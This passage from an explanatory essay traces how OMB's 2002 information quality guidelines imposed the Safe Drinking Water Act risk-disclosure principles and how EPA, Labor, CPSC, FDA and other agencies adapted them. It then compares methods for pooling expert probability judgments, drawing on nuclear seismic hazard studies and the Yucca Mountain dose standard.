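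Four days later Graham signed OMB's first final guidelines. In the introduction, OMB quoted the SDWA principles almost in full and urged each agency to evaluate whether adopting or adapting them "would be appropriate". The numbered paragraphs that agencies had to follow did not mention the principles, so an agency could consider them and decline to adopt them.

OMB then took another month of comments on its proposal that influential results be "capable of being substantially reproduced," meaning that someone who reanalyzed the same data with the same methods would get similar results. Many commenters had already objected to this standard. The revised guidelines, which Graham signed on December 21, 2001, changed it and added paragraph V.3.b.ii.C, under which agencies that analyze health, safety or environmental risks "shall either adopt or adapt" the principles that Congress had set in the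 1996 amendments. OMB said it had included the principles "as suggested in several comments," but did not name the commenters. Readers of the September request for comments had little reason to expect this addition. OMB published the revised guidelines on January 3, 2002, and reprinted them on February 22 because the first printing contained numerous errors.

When OMB made the principles mandatory, it also narrowed their scope. The September suggestion had covered scientific and statistical information in general, but the new paragraph covers only analyses of risk. OMB also tightened its definition of "influential" information. In September, information qualified if an agency expected it to have important consequences for "specific technologies, substances, products or firms". Under the final definition, an agency must reasonably be able to determine that the information has "a clear and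 substantial impact" on important public policies or important private decisions. OMB placed the new paragraph among its rules for influential information, so a risk estimate that hurts one small manufacturer may not be covered.

### How the wording changed

OMB's introduction to the 2002 guidelines reproduces the statutory text with changes in square brackets. The table compares the 1996 provisions with OMB's version.

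| | 1996 Act | OMB's 2002 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | EPA | All agencies subject to the Paperwork Reduction Act |
| Effects | "public health effects" | "[risk] effects" |
| Hazards | Contaminants in public water supplies | Risks to human health, safety and the environment |
| Documents that need the five items | Public documents supporting a drinking-water regulation | Risk analyses "maintained or disseminated by the agencies" |
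| Central figure | "expected risk or central estimate of risk" | The same words |

The brackets appear only in the introduction. Paragraph V.3.b.ii.C cites the U.S. Code, where the original wording still applies. Agencies therefore had to adopt or adapt a text about public health effects, with OMB's edited quotation as a guide to reading it. "Risk effects" is awkward, since a risk is already the chance of some effect, but OMB needed a broader term if the principles were to cover harm to a river or a fish population. OMB left the central estimate undefined. An analyst studying tap water knows that the population is people and the harm is illness, but an analyst studying an ecological risk has to decide what the population is and what counts as harm before estimating anything.

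OMB's quotation also omits the words "in carrying out this section", which begin the statute's duty to use the best available science and limit it to drinking-water standards. OMB did note that Congress had adopted the standard "for health decisions under the Safe Drinking Water Act".

OMB explained the choice between adopting and adapting in one sentence of the guidelines. It said the word "adapt" gives agencies "flexibility in applying these principles to various types of risk assessment". OMB did not specify how much an agency could change the principles, or whether an adapted version had to keep the central estimate.

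Some commenters had warned that the peer-review and reproducibility standards could delay information that doctors and patients need. OMB told health agencies to interpret those standards so that vital information still arrives on time. It also let agencies temporarily waive information quality standards, including the SDWA principles, in "urgent situations", such as "imminent threats to public health or homeland security". An agency can use this waiver only as far as its own guidelines allow.

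### OIRA reviews the drafts

Agencies had to send OMB their draft guidelines by August 1, 2002, and publish final ones by October 1. On June 10, Graham sent them comments on the drafts he had seen so far. In *Agency Draft Information Quality Guidelines*, Graham (2002) found that some agencies had discussed the SDWA principles, some had discussed them only in a limited context, and others had not mentioned them. He told agencies likely to use or release influential risk analyses to state clearly that they were adopting the principles, or to justify how they were adapting them and for what kinds of information. OMB's published guidelines had let agencies adapt the principles without a justification.

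Graham also addressed a conflict between the statute and OMB's paragraph. The statute's five disclosure items apply to a document "in support of a regulation", so an agency that took those words literally could have exempted every other risk assessment. The Food and Drug Administration's draft applied the principles to any risk assessment it made public, and Graham called this "the proper approach". Under that approach, an influential report like EPA's on second-hand smoke would have to follow the principles even though no regulation depended on it.

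Graham also wanted each agency to adopt OMB's definitions of quality as explicit goals, because otherwise people filing complaints would have "no benchmark" to cite. Agencies had to set deadlines for answering complaints, and could put the burden of proof on the person who complained. They could handle most complaints about a proposed regulation through the ordinary comment process. But if an agency released a risk assessment before proposing the regulation, and the proposal wasn't imminent, Graham thought people should be able to challenge the assessment separately, because it might have effects beyond the regulation.

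### Did section 515 allow it?

EPA's draft became the main test of what "adapt" meant. The agency proposed to adapt the principles for its assessments of human health risks, and asked the public how it should treat safety and environmental risks. BNA's *EPA Proposed Guidance on Data Quality Draws Fire From Industry, Advocacy Groups* (2002), a trade news report, described the response. Representative Billy Tauzin of Louisiana, who had helped write the 1996 amendments, wanted EPA to use the principles in all its risk assessments. He called the draft "inconsistent with law" and complained of "completely open-ended loopholes". The American Chemistry Council, which represents large chemical companies, asked EPA to presume that the principles apply unless they prove impractical in a particular case.

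The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness thought an agency should be excused from adopting the principles only if it did no health risk assessments or if another statute set conflicting standards for them. If there was a conflict, the Center wanted the agency to identify it, try to reconcile the two standards and invite public comment on the attempt. The Center objected that EPA had not explained how or why it would adapt the part on presenting risks.

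Environmental and health groups wanted EPA to keep the principles out of its other programs. NRDC argued that under the principles, EPA would decide whether to act based on the estimated size of a risk. If the estimate was small, NRDC said, "rather than erring on the side of caution, we would refrain from acting". It argued that this would effectively repeal parts of the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. The American Lung Association asked EPA not to apply the principles under any other statute.

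McGarity and colleagues later made the fullest case that OMB had exceeded its authority. They argued that Congress has set different standards of evidence in different laws, and that most are less prescriptive than the Safe Drinking Water Act's. The standard is the best available evidence in the Occupational Safety and Health Act and the "latest scientific knowledge" in the Clean Air Act. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, industry groups asked the Supreme Court to rule that the Clean Air Act requires a quantitative risk assessment for national air standards, and the Court declined. McGarity and colleagues concluded that OMB could not use section 515 to apply one law's requirements to all the others.

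Section 515 does not support Tauzin's position, because it never mentions the SDWA principles. EPA's only duty to use them outside drinking water came from OMB's paragraph, which expressly allows an agency to adapt them. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness had a stronger case when it objected that EPA had not explained its choice, since Graham soon required agencies to justify adapting the principles. Some companies nevertheless treated the principles as binding. In a petition about EPA's chemical databases, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce claimed that EPA had adopted the drinking-water standard, although EPA had only adapted it.

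The opponents' argument is only partly right. McGarity and colleagues wrote that the only explicit instruction from Congress concerned procedures for correcting data. But section 515 lists those procedures separately from the duty to ensure and maximize quality and objectivity, and someone had to define those words. Section 515 also requires OMB to issue the guidelines under an existing provision of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets it set "policies, principles, standards, and guidelines" for the information agencies disseminate. That authority covers a rule that a published risk estimate should come with its bounds, its uncertainties and the contrary studies.

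The case for the other half of the SDWA principles is weaker. The science clause governs the evidence EPA may rely on when it acts, whereas section 515 covers information that agencies give the public. Section 515 does not authorize OMB to change the evidence that the Clean Air Act or any other statute requires for a decision. OMB's paragraph also covers analyses "maintained or disseminated" by an agency, which goes slightly too far. Section 515 provides for the correction of information "maintained *and* disseminated", so an analysis that an agency keeps to itself should fall outside it. The history also supports the opponents, because in 1995 the House passed general rules for risk assessment and the Senate did not.

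NRDC's prediction is harder to reconcile with the wording. The disclosure items don't tell an agency when to act, and EPA set a health goal of zero for arsenic while it was subject to them. NRDC made a better argument when it complained, in a passage McGarity and colleagues quoted, that OMB was pushing agencies toward numerical estimates where the science supported only a qualitative judgment. A central estimate has to be a number, or at least a point on some scale. The statute's phrase "to the extent practicable" gives an agency some room to leave the number out, and permission to "adapt" the rule gives it more. But a regulator that publishes a low central estimate may still find a strict rule harder to defend, even if no law makes the estimate decisive.

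### Corrections and lawsuits

In 2002 EPA said the guidelines were only guidance, while the Chamber of Commerce said they were rules enforceable in court. Graham warned agencies that their own disclaimers "might not be controlling in the event of litigation".

An affected person can ask an agency to correct information and, if it refuses, can appeal within the agency. But in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that section 515 gives outsiders no legal right to information or to its correctness. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. EPA* (2015) that almost every court to consider the question had found that the law creates no enforceable rights. Anyone who wants a judge to review a missing central estimate therefore needs another law, as Waukesha had in the Safe Drinking Water Act.

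## How the agencies rewrote the rule

Most federal agencies finished their information quality guidelines around October 1, 2002. OMB had told agencies that analyze risks to adopt or adapt the SDWA principles. The Center for Effective Government's *Agencies Finalize Data Quality Guidelines* reports that all of them said they would adapt the principles, but it also quotes a passage in which the Department of Labor "hereby adopts" them for most of its programs. The Labor Department's two safety agencies wrote their own versions, as did EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). These versions differ mainly in how they treat evidence that hasn't been peer-reviewed and in when they let an agency leave out the central estimate.

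### EPA

EPA must still follow the original text for drinking water. Its final guidelines of October 2002 apply an adapted text to influential assessments of health, safety or environmental risks in its other programs, which cover air, waste, pesticides and industrial chemicals. Commenters had complained that the draft did not explain how EPA was changing the principles, so the final version describes four changes and the reasons for them.

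Under EPA's version, the principles apply only as far as they are "consistent with Agency statutes and existing legislative regulations". Legislative regulations are those with the force of law. EPA gave the example of the Food Quality Protection Act, which has its own requirements for assessing pesticide risks. Deferring to statutes changed little, because a guideline cannot override a statute, but it partly answers McGarity and colleagues' complaint that OMB was imposing one law's standards on all the others. Deferring to existing regulations goes further, because EPA wrote those itself and could have revised some of them to fit the principles.

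EPA also loosened the science clause. In the 1996 Act, the phrase "to the extent practicable" qualifies only the five disclosure items. EPA moved it to the opening sentence, so that it also qualifies the duty to use the best available science. The agency's main reasons were time and cost. Companies send it more than 1,000 notices of new chemicals a year, and it generally has 90 days to review each one. It may have less time in an emergency. When EPA allowed the use of an unregistered pesticide to clear anthrax from a Senate office building, the urgency limited its scientific review.

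EPA also made peer review conditional. The Act calls for "the best available, peer-reviewed science", while EPA's version calls for the best available science, "including, when available, peer reviewed science". Much of what EPA knows about pesticides comes from studies that it requires manufacturers to submit. Agency scientists check that these studies followed official test guidelines and good laboratory practice, but the studies don't have to be peer-reviewed, and some are confidential. EPA also relies on accident reports, which helped persuade it that people living in homes treated with the termite killers chlordane and heptachlor could be exposed to those chemicals. Reports of bird and fish kills were important to its assessments of the pesticides phorate and terbufos. EPA said it would consider all this evidence together and would generally give more weight to a well-developed, peer-reviewed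 study than to a weaker one without review.

For ecological risks, EPA replaced "population" with "assessment endpoint", which means the thing to be protected and the attribute that matters. The thing can be a species such as the piping plover, a community of bottom-dwelling animals or a whole wetland, and the attribute can be its abundance, the number of species in it or how well it functions. This definition does not settle what a central estimate would be. An analyst can estimate the expected fall in the number of plovers, but a wetland's function has no middle value until someone chooses a scale for it. EPA's rule, read literally, also requires a central estimate of "human health risk" for an ecological endpoint.

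EPA's list of changes omits two that also matter. The Act's science clause governs the evidence EPA uses when it acts, whereas the adapted clause begins by requiring that "the substance of the information is accurate, reliable and unbiased". That is closer to section 515, which concerns published information. EPA also dropped the words "in support of a regulation", so its five disclosure items apply to any influential risk assessment it makes public, as Graham had wanted. In this respect EPA's version is broader than the original.

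EPA kept the phrase "expected risk or central estimate" without defining it. Some commenters had urged EPA to adapt the principles because a central estimate might not suit every assessment. Assessors often begin with a screening assessment, which uses protective assumptions to see whether a risk could exist, and do a more detailed assessment only if it could. In an appendix, EPA said a screening assessment may produce neither a central estimate nor upper and lower bounds. It can still support a decision, such as approving a new use of a pesticide or leaving very low levels of contamination in place.

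Addenda to the guidelines, the latest from April 2024, have mostly updated contact details, job titles and web links, and have not changed the adapted principles. But since 2020, EPA has kept the appendix only as an archived document for historical context, so its clearest statement that an assessment may lack a central estimate is no longer part of the current text.

### The Department of Labor

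The Department of Labor (2002) wrote one version of the principles for health risks and another for safety risks. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) do most of the department's risk analysis, generally to support new rules. The department did not expect its other programs to analyze risks. It adopted the original text only for those programs, "to deal with unforeseen contingencies".

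The health version keeps the five disclosure items almost word for word, including the central estimate. It keeps the reference to peer-reviewed science, but also lets the agencies use exposure measurements from inspections, expert testimony and public comments. The department explained that the laws behind OSHA and MSHA require health standards based on the "best available evidence", and that the agencies must consider everything people submit during a rulemaking. Few peer-reviewed studies measure workers' exposure to a substance in each industry. The agencies usually get this information from inspections, site visits, government research, and data that companies and unions send them.

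The department explained its choices in part by describing what OSHA and MSHA had been reporting. Its description comes closer to defining the central estimate than anything in EPA's guidelines. OSHA and MSHA's "best estimate" of a health risk was typically a maximum-likelihood estimate from a curve fitted to data on exposure and illness, like the National Research Council's figures for arsenic. The two agencies typically also reported statistical upper limits.

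A maximum-likelihood estimate of a risk is the value that best fits the data. It is not the expected risk, because it doesn't account for how likely other values are or how much worse they would be. Suppose none of fifty exposed animals develops a tumor. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the risk is zero, although a true risk of almost 6 percent would produce the same result one time in twenty. Reporting the upper limit next to the estimate shows that the risk could be higher. But both figures depend on the chosen curve, and at low doses a different curve can change the estimate by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

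Safety risks, such as falls and machinery accidents, are easier to count. For these, the Labor Department replaced the expected risk and central estimate with "best estimates" of the number or rate of deaths, injuries or illnesses each year. The agencies must also estimate how many workers are at risk in each industry and give the possible range for their best estimate of the number or rate of injuries. They rely mainly on official injury statistics, accident reports and testimony from people who have dealt with the hazard.

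The safety version lacks the word "expected", but an analyst who follows it can usually work out an expected risk. If an industry has 400,000 workers at risk and one kind of accident kills about 20 of them each year, the average risk is about 5 in 100,000 per worker per year. The risk in one occupation can be much higher than this average. The calculation also depends on a record of past accidents. A new machine that has not yet hurt anyone would have an annual count of zero, and the safety version gives no method for estimating its risk.

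### Consumer products, food and drugs

CPSC writes safety standards for household products and arranges recalls. It first issued guidelines in 2002 and revised parts of them in response to an April 2019 OMB memorandum. The revised *Information Quality Guidelines* has one version of the principles for quantitative risk assessments and another for assessments that are hard to quantify. CPSC says that many of its actions rest on experts' judgments of the available data and are "essentially qualitative". It considers such assessments usually good enough for regulation and elaborate estimates that extrapolate beyond the data unnecessary.

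The qualitative version keeps a softened science clause and the requirement that information be "comprehensive, informative, and understandable", but drops all five disclosure items. Without a number, CPSC can't give a central estimate or bounds. Its reasons for avoiding quantitative estimates do not explain why it dropped the other three items, because an agency can name the people at risk, describe the main uncertainties and cite studies with contrary findings without using numbers.

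FDA's *Guidelines for Ensuring the Quality of Information Disseminated to the Public*, last revised in 2003, make the same division and defend it in nearly the same words. Both agencies say that they generally carry out such assessments for "non-cancer-causing hazards". CPSC's qualitative version applies to "product approval actions", though CPSC's description of its mission does not include approving products. FDA does approve drugs and medical devices, so CPSC probably took the phrase from FDA's guidelines, which suggests that it did not derive this part of its rule from its own work.

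Some of FDA's reasons do fit its work. Most of its product approvals depend on studies by the companies that want to sell the products. The companies keep most of this information confidential, so formal peer review is rare, although FDA shows some of the data to scientific advisory committees. This confidentiality is a good reason to relax the peer-review requirement, but it has no bearing on whether an estimate should be numerical. FDA's other examples are rules on application contents, electronic labeling and manufacturers' reporting of side effects. These rules are mostly about paperwork and have little to do with whether the risk of a drug or device can be estimated.

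FDA and CPSC each have a version of the rule for quantitative assessments. FDA had already worked on several assessments of food risks, including *Salmonella* in eggs and *Listeria* in ready-to-eat foods. CPSC's quantitative version keeps the central estimate and the bounds. Its science clause doesn't mention peer review but, unlike the Act, requires the agency to list relevant studies it left out of its estimate and explain why. CPSC says it rarely performs quantitative assessments, but it has since issued additional guidance on analyzing uncertainty and variability for long-term hazards.

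The table compares the clauses that changed most.

| Version | Peer review | Who or what is at risk | Central figure | Bounds | Studies to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 Act | "Best available, peer-reviewed science" | Each population | "Expected risk or central estimate" | Each appropriate upper or lower bound | Peer-reviewed studies for and against |
| EPA | "When available" | Each population or ecological endpoint | Kept | Kept | Peer-reviewed studies for and against |
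| Department of Labor, health | Kept, with other evidence allowed | Each population | Kept | Kept | Any data or studies, peer-reviewed where available |
| Department of Labor, safety | Kept, alongside injury statistics | Number of workers, by industry | "Best estimates" of yearly deaths, injuries or illnesses | "Possible range" | Any data or studies, peer-reviewed if available |
| CPSC, quantitative | Not mentioned | Each population | Kept | Kept | Studies left out, with reasons |
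| CPSC, qualitative | "Where available" | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

The last column shows a gap in EPA's version. EPA may base an estimate on a manufacturer's unreviewed study, but it only has to list the peer-reviewed studies that support or contradict the estimate. An unreviewed study that contradicts the estimate could go unmentioned, although EPA says it considers such studies. When the Labor Department widened the range of evidence its agencies could use, it avoided this gap by extending the disclosure item to all kinds of data.

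### Which analyses count as influential

Because OMB tied the principles to influential information, an agency can also limit where they apply by treating few of its analyses as influential. EPA's definition is fairly broad. It covers information behind the agency's most important actions and behind rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. It also covers major scientific work that must go through peer review, whether or not a regulation depends on it. A report like the one on second-hand smoke would probably qualify.

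FDA tied its definition more closely to official action. It counts information as influential if the information results from or supports an action that will probably have an annual effect of $100 million or more, or will materially harm the economy, public health or certain other interests. In June 2002 Graham had praised FDA's draft for applying the principles to any risk assessment the agency made public. Under the final definition, the principles appear not to apply to an assessment unconnected to any agency action.

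The Labor Department also used $100 million as its benchmark and told its agencies to treat close cases as not influential. A cost of only $20 per employer could still count as influential if it fell on enough employers. But economic effect is a poor guide to the size of a risk. A hazard in a small trade might kill a large share of its workers but cost far less than $100 million a year to control, and an analysis of it might not have to give a central estimate for that reason alone.

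The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants. Its *Applying OMB Peer Review Guidelines* defines scientific information as influential if it is highly likely to have a clear and substantial impact and affects decisions about a broad class of applicants or licensees. A risk estimate for a single plant would not normally meet this test, however serious the possible accident, though the commission can make exceptions case by case. CPSC gives no threshold of its own but says that most of the information it releases is not influential.

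### Agencies that did not expect to assess risks

In the spring of 2002, the Center for Effective Government's *Agency Data Quality Guidelines Issued* found that most of the smaller agencies' drafts simply repeated OMB's text. By October, several agencies whose drafts had ignored the principles had added a short section in which they explained that they did not usually assess risks but would adapt the principles where they applied. This let them comply with OMB's instruction without deciding how they would adapt the principles.

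*The Information Quality Act* (Ressmeyer 2006), a law student's article, found that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, had neither adopted nor adapted the principles. It also found that the FCC's guidelines didn't acknowledge that the agency analyzed risks to health, safety or the environment. Ressmeyer contrasted the FCC with several agencies that applied the principles to their risk analyses, including the Department of Energy, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

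Ressmeyer's best evidence was the FCC's regulation of radio waves. The commission limits people's exposure to radiation from antennas, makes licenses conditional on meeting those limits, and publishes information about possible effects such as cataracts and cancer. It set the limits to protect health, so an analysis supporting them is an analysis of a health risk. If the FCC published a new analysis that counted as influential, OMB's paragraph would apply to it whether or not the FCC's own guidelines mentioned that paragraph.

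She also argued that the principles cover research on television, including studies that link violent programs to aggression and food advertising to childhood obesity. OMB's wording does not exclude social science, and obesity is a health problem. But part of her evidence came from speeches that one FCC commissioner gave in 1999 and 2000, before the guidelines existed. OMB's definition of information also excludes statements that an agency clearly presents as someone's opinion. Her argument would apply better to a study that the FCC itself had published to justify a rule. Even then, choosing the figure to report could be hard. To estimate how much more often children who watch violent programs behave aggressively, an analyst would first have to decide what counts as aggression and whether the programs caused it.

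### Did the changes empty the rule?

Representative Tauzin had complained of "completely open-ended loopholes" in EPA's draft, and other commenters asked why EPA needed to qualify the duty to use the best available science. EPA replied that most environmental laws require it to prevent harm, and that for many risks "data are sparse and consensus about assumptions is rare". It warned that "refusing to act until data quality improves can result in substantial harm" to people and the environment.

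This reply justifies the change to the peer-review requirement. If EPA had to ignore everything that reviewers had not approved, it could not have used the accident reports about termite killers in homes. It would also have had to ignore or redo many of the manufacturers' studies that its pesticide program depends on. The Act also allows data "collected by accepted methods or best available methods", but EPA pointed out that accident reports may not meet that description either.

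It is a weaker argument for applying "to the extent practicable" to the whole science clause. An agency with sparse data can already meet the "best available" standard. In the anthrax case, the best available evidence was what EPA could gather in time. The added phrase lets EPA stop short of the best science it could obtain if getting it would cost too much or take too long. EPA made a similar point when it defended simpler assessments where more work would add a lot of cost without changing the decision. That is a reasonable way to use a limited budget, but the agency has to judge beforehand that further research would not change the decision, and a critic may have no way to check that judgment.

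The exception for screening assessments is sound when the assessment finds the risk acceptable. If a risk is acceptable even under assumptions that exaggerate it, the central estimate will normally be acceptable too. For very uncertain risks, the mean of a lognormal distribution can be higher than its 95th percentile, but a screening assessment usually combines several cautious assumptions. If an assessor multiplies the 95th percentiles of three equally uncertain, independent lognormal factors, the mean of the combined risk exceeds that product only when the combined risk's 95th percentile is more than about 12,000 times its median. Few risks that an agency would clear by screening are likely to be that uncertain, provided the assessor has not left out an important source of harm.

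When screening suggests a possible danger, a deliberately exaggerated figure is no longer enough, because it can't show whether the true risk is large or whether one flagged chemical is worse than another. An agency that restricted a chemical on the basis of screening alone would repeat the mistake Nichols and Zeckhauser described, in which uneven caution leads regulators to control the wrong substance. EPA's guidelines instead call for a more refined assessment, which can supply the central estimate.

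Sparse data are also a poor reason to leave out the other disclosures. An agency can say how uncertain its estimate is without better evidence, and readers especially need to know this when the evidence is thin. EPA kept the items on uncertainty and contrary studies, so the charge that it emptied the rule is mostly wrong. The charge fits CPSC's qualitative version much better, since it drops those items for the kind of assessment CPSC does most often.

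Ressmeyer reported the opposite worry, that the principles were too strict a standard for risk analysis in general. Critics feared that the principles would use up agencies' limited resources and slow regulation, although some laws require agencies to take precautions before the evidence is complete. Writing the disclosures does take staff time, and an industry that opposes a rule can look for faults in them. But the qualifications that Tauzin disliked reduce this danger, since they let an agency act on incomplete evidence as long as it says what is missing.

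Courts have generally refused to enforce the guidelines when an agency ignores them, and the Department of Labor wrote that its own guidelines impose no binding obligations. The usual remedy is to ask the agency for a correction. At EPA, the person who asks must show that the information breaks the guidelines, and since 2019 the agency has aimed to respond within 120 days instead of 90. Three senior EPA officials decide any appeal. Someone who complained about a missing central estimate would have to persuade EPA that the assessment was influential and that producing the estimate was practicable.

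## Reporting one number when experts disagree, from nuclear safety to air pollution

Regulators often have to rely on figures from experts who disagree, but none of the agencies' versions of the SDWA principles explains how to find a central estimate from such figures. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) cites several estimates of the yearly chance that volcanic activity will disrupt a planned nuclear waste repository. They range from 5.4 in 10 billion to 1 in a million, a factor of about 1,850. Over a million years, the lowest estimate implies about a 0.05 percent chance of at least one disruption, and the highest implies a 63 percent chance.

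An agency can collect such judgments through expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from experts. EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) describes the usual procedure. An analyst meets each expert in private, settles exactly what the question means, warns about common biases and then asks for probabilities. The expert might name one value that the true figure has an even chance of exceeding and another that it has only a small chance of exceeding. For a single event, the expert can adjust a colored wedge on a wheel until a spinner seems as likely to land on the wedge as the event is to happen. The analyst then checks the answers for consistency. Each expert's judgment remains separate, and someone has to decide whether to combine them by a formula, a step statisticians call pooling.

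### Four formulas

Suppose that n experts give probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the same event. Their arithmetic mean is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n. This is the right formula if one expert has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. The best argument for the mean is that it gives the expected value that benefit-cost analysis needs. Also, if the experts estimate the chances of two accidents that cannot both happen, the two means add up to the mean chance of either accident.

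The median is the middle estimate when the estimates are ranked, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of them. Because it depends mostly on the ranking, an expert who misunderstood the question or has a reason to exaggerate can hardly move it, which matters most on a small panel. But the median ignores how high the upper estimates are. If three of five experts put the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 and two put it at 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 100,000.

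To take the geometric mean of odds, an analyst first converts each expert's probability p into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). The pooled odds are O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O ÷ (1 + O). This method suits experts who share the same evidence and are as likely to give odds ten times too low as ten times too high. If new evidence triples every expert's odds, it also triples the pooled odds, so the analyst gets the same result by pooling before or after the update. The arithmetic mean of probabilities lacks this property. However, if one expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others think.

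The table shows what the three formulas give when five experts put the chance of an accident at 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.065% |
| Lowest estimate falls to 1 in a billion | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.016% |
| Highest estimate rises to 1 in 2 | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.10% |

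The arithmetic mean of the original estimates is 34 times the geometric mean of odds, and higher than four of the five estimates. It depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's estimate. The geometric mean is sensitive to both the highest and lowest estimates, and falls by a factor of four when the least worried expert's estimate changes from one tiny probability to another.

Roger Cooke's Classical Model keeps the arithmetic mean but gives the experts unequal weights, so the result is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights sum to one. The weights come from a test in which each expert answers "seed" questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. Cooke (2007) described the goal of such structured methods as treating expert judgments as scientific data, which means checking them against known results. In the common version, the expert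 gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each question. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and for a well-calibrated expert the true answers should fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time.

The analyst compares those expected shares, q₁ to q₄, with the observed shares, s₁ to s₄, by calculating 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ qᵢ), where N is the number of questions. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If an expert answers ten questions and the four intervals catch 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, the statistic is 0.89 and the score is about 0.83. If an overconfident colleague's intervals catch 2, 2, 3 and 3, half the true answers fall outside the 90 percent range, the statistic is 10.6 and the score is about 0.014. The analyst weights each expert by multiplying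 this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, because anyone can be right with a wide enough range. Experts below a cutoff get no weight. If these two are equally precise and both pass the cutoff, the first gets about sixty times the weight of the second.

Weights like these can change the result greatly. If the most worried expert in the table had a weight of 2 percent instead of 20, and the other four shared the rest equally, the pooled probability would fall from 2.2 percent to about 0.5 percent.

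The method assumes that skill on the seed questions carries over to the question that matters. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) argued for it by citing its use during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and validation research that included 33 professional studies conducted after 2006. That research used cross-validation, in which an analyst sets the weights with some of the seed questions and tests the pooled answer on the others. This is a fair test, and harder than scoring the experts on the questions that set their weights. But cross-validation can't cover quantities that nobody will measure, and good seed questions are hard to find for an event with no close precedent, such as an AI catastrophe. EPA's task force noted that simple averages are the easiest to use and often perform well.

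### When the experts hold different models

David Keith, who had recently worked with M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University on a study of climate scientists' judgments, argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that analysts sometimes should not combine them at all. His main objection was that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If nine experts believe one theory and a tenth believes another, weighting them equally gives the second theory a 10 percent chance. Adding ten more experts who believe the first theory lowers that chance to 5 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the world.

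Keith instead proposes carrying each expert's view through the policy analysis separately. If every view favors the same policy, the disagreement doesn't matter for the decision. If not, the policy maker can look for an option that works tolerably well under all of them, or one that is easy to change later. In the same journal issue, Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes explored adaptive strategies of this kind for climate change.

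EPA's task force drew on Keith's argument to form a rough test, in which the analyst compares the gap between the experts with each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging may cancel out noise when the experts' distributions overlap heavily, but if each expert is confident and they are far apart, the average may describe a state of the world that none of them considers possible. Finkel had made the same complaint about EPA's compromise figure for dioxin. The task force also warned that experts' training can cause such gaps. Epidemiologists tend to trust studies of people and doubt animal experiments, while toxicologists may do the opposite.

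Keith's objection is stronger against pooling experts' views by head count than against pooling them at all, because a regulator who must choose between two policies gives weight to some view by choosing. Suppose a rule costs $100 million, and its benefits are $20 million under one expert's model and $400 million under another's. The rule's expected benefits exceed its cost if the second model has more than about a 21 percent chance of being right. An agency can publish that break-even figure without claiming to know the chance, and readers can then see how much the decision depends on the weights.

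### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant must withstand the earthquakes that could plausibly strike its site. Seismologists describe the danger with a hazard curve, which gives the yearly chance that shaking will exceed each level of strength. Large earthquakes are rare in the central and eastern United States, so experts have few records to work from and must judge where earthquakes can start, how often they occur and how quickly the shaking fades with distance.

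Two large studies in the 1980s collected such judgments for the same region. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used eleven experts on earthquake sources and five on ground motion. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power companies fund, used six teams of earth scientists. At many sites, Livermore's mean hazard was much higher than the institute's, although the medians were closer together. This was partly because one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts favored a model that predicted unusually strong shaking. That model raised the mean considerably but had much less effect on the median, as did the most worried expert in the table.

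The commission, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the institute then sponsored a review by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. In 1997 the committee concluded that many of the pitfalls in such studies are procedural, not technical. It advised analysts to represent the range of views in the whole informed scientific community instead of mechanically averaging the panel's views. This partly meets Keith's objection, because the result should no longer depend on how many followers of each theory joined the panel. But it gives the analysts running the study more influence over the weights, so they have to explain and document their choices.

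The commission's guidance on new plants, Regulatory Guide 1.165 (1997), used the median. It set the design earthquake at the level of shaking whose median yearly probability of being exceeded was 1 in 100,000. Using the median made the standard less sensitive to which of the two studies an applicant used. Regulatory Guide 1.208 (2007) offered a different approach based on mean hazard curves, with a target of about 1 in 100,000 a year for the mean frequency at which important structures begin to suffer significant permanent deformation. This approach replaced the median with the mean and also applied the target to the start of damage instead of the level of shaking.

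A mean suits the later goal better because that goal is a target for how often damage should occur, averaged over everything the experts are unsure about, including the possibility that the most pessimistic ground-motion model is right. Using the median in 1997 made the two studies look more consistent but didn't show that the high estimates were wrong.

### Radiation doses at Yucca Mountain

The choice between mean and median became a public dispute at Yucca Mountain. Under a 1992 law, EPA sets the radiation dose limit for people living near the repository. DOE has to show that the repository would meet this limit, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to grant a license. To make its case, DOE runs a computer model many times with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how fast the waste containers corrode, and gets a distribution of yearly doses.

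EPA's 2001 standard limited the radiation dose to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit set aside the 10,000-year cutoff. The law required EPA's standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, and the academy had advised measuring compliance at the time of greatest risk, within a period of about a million years.

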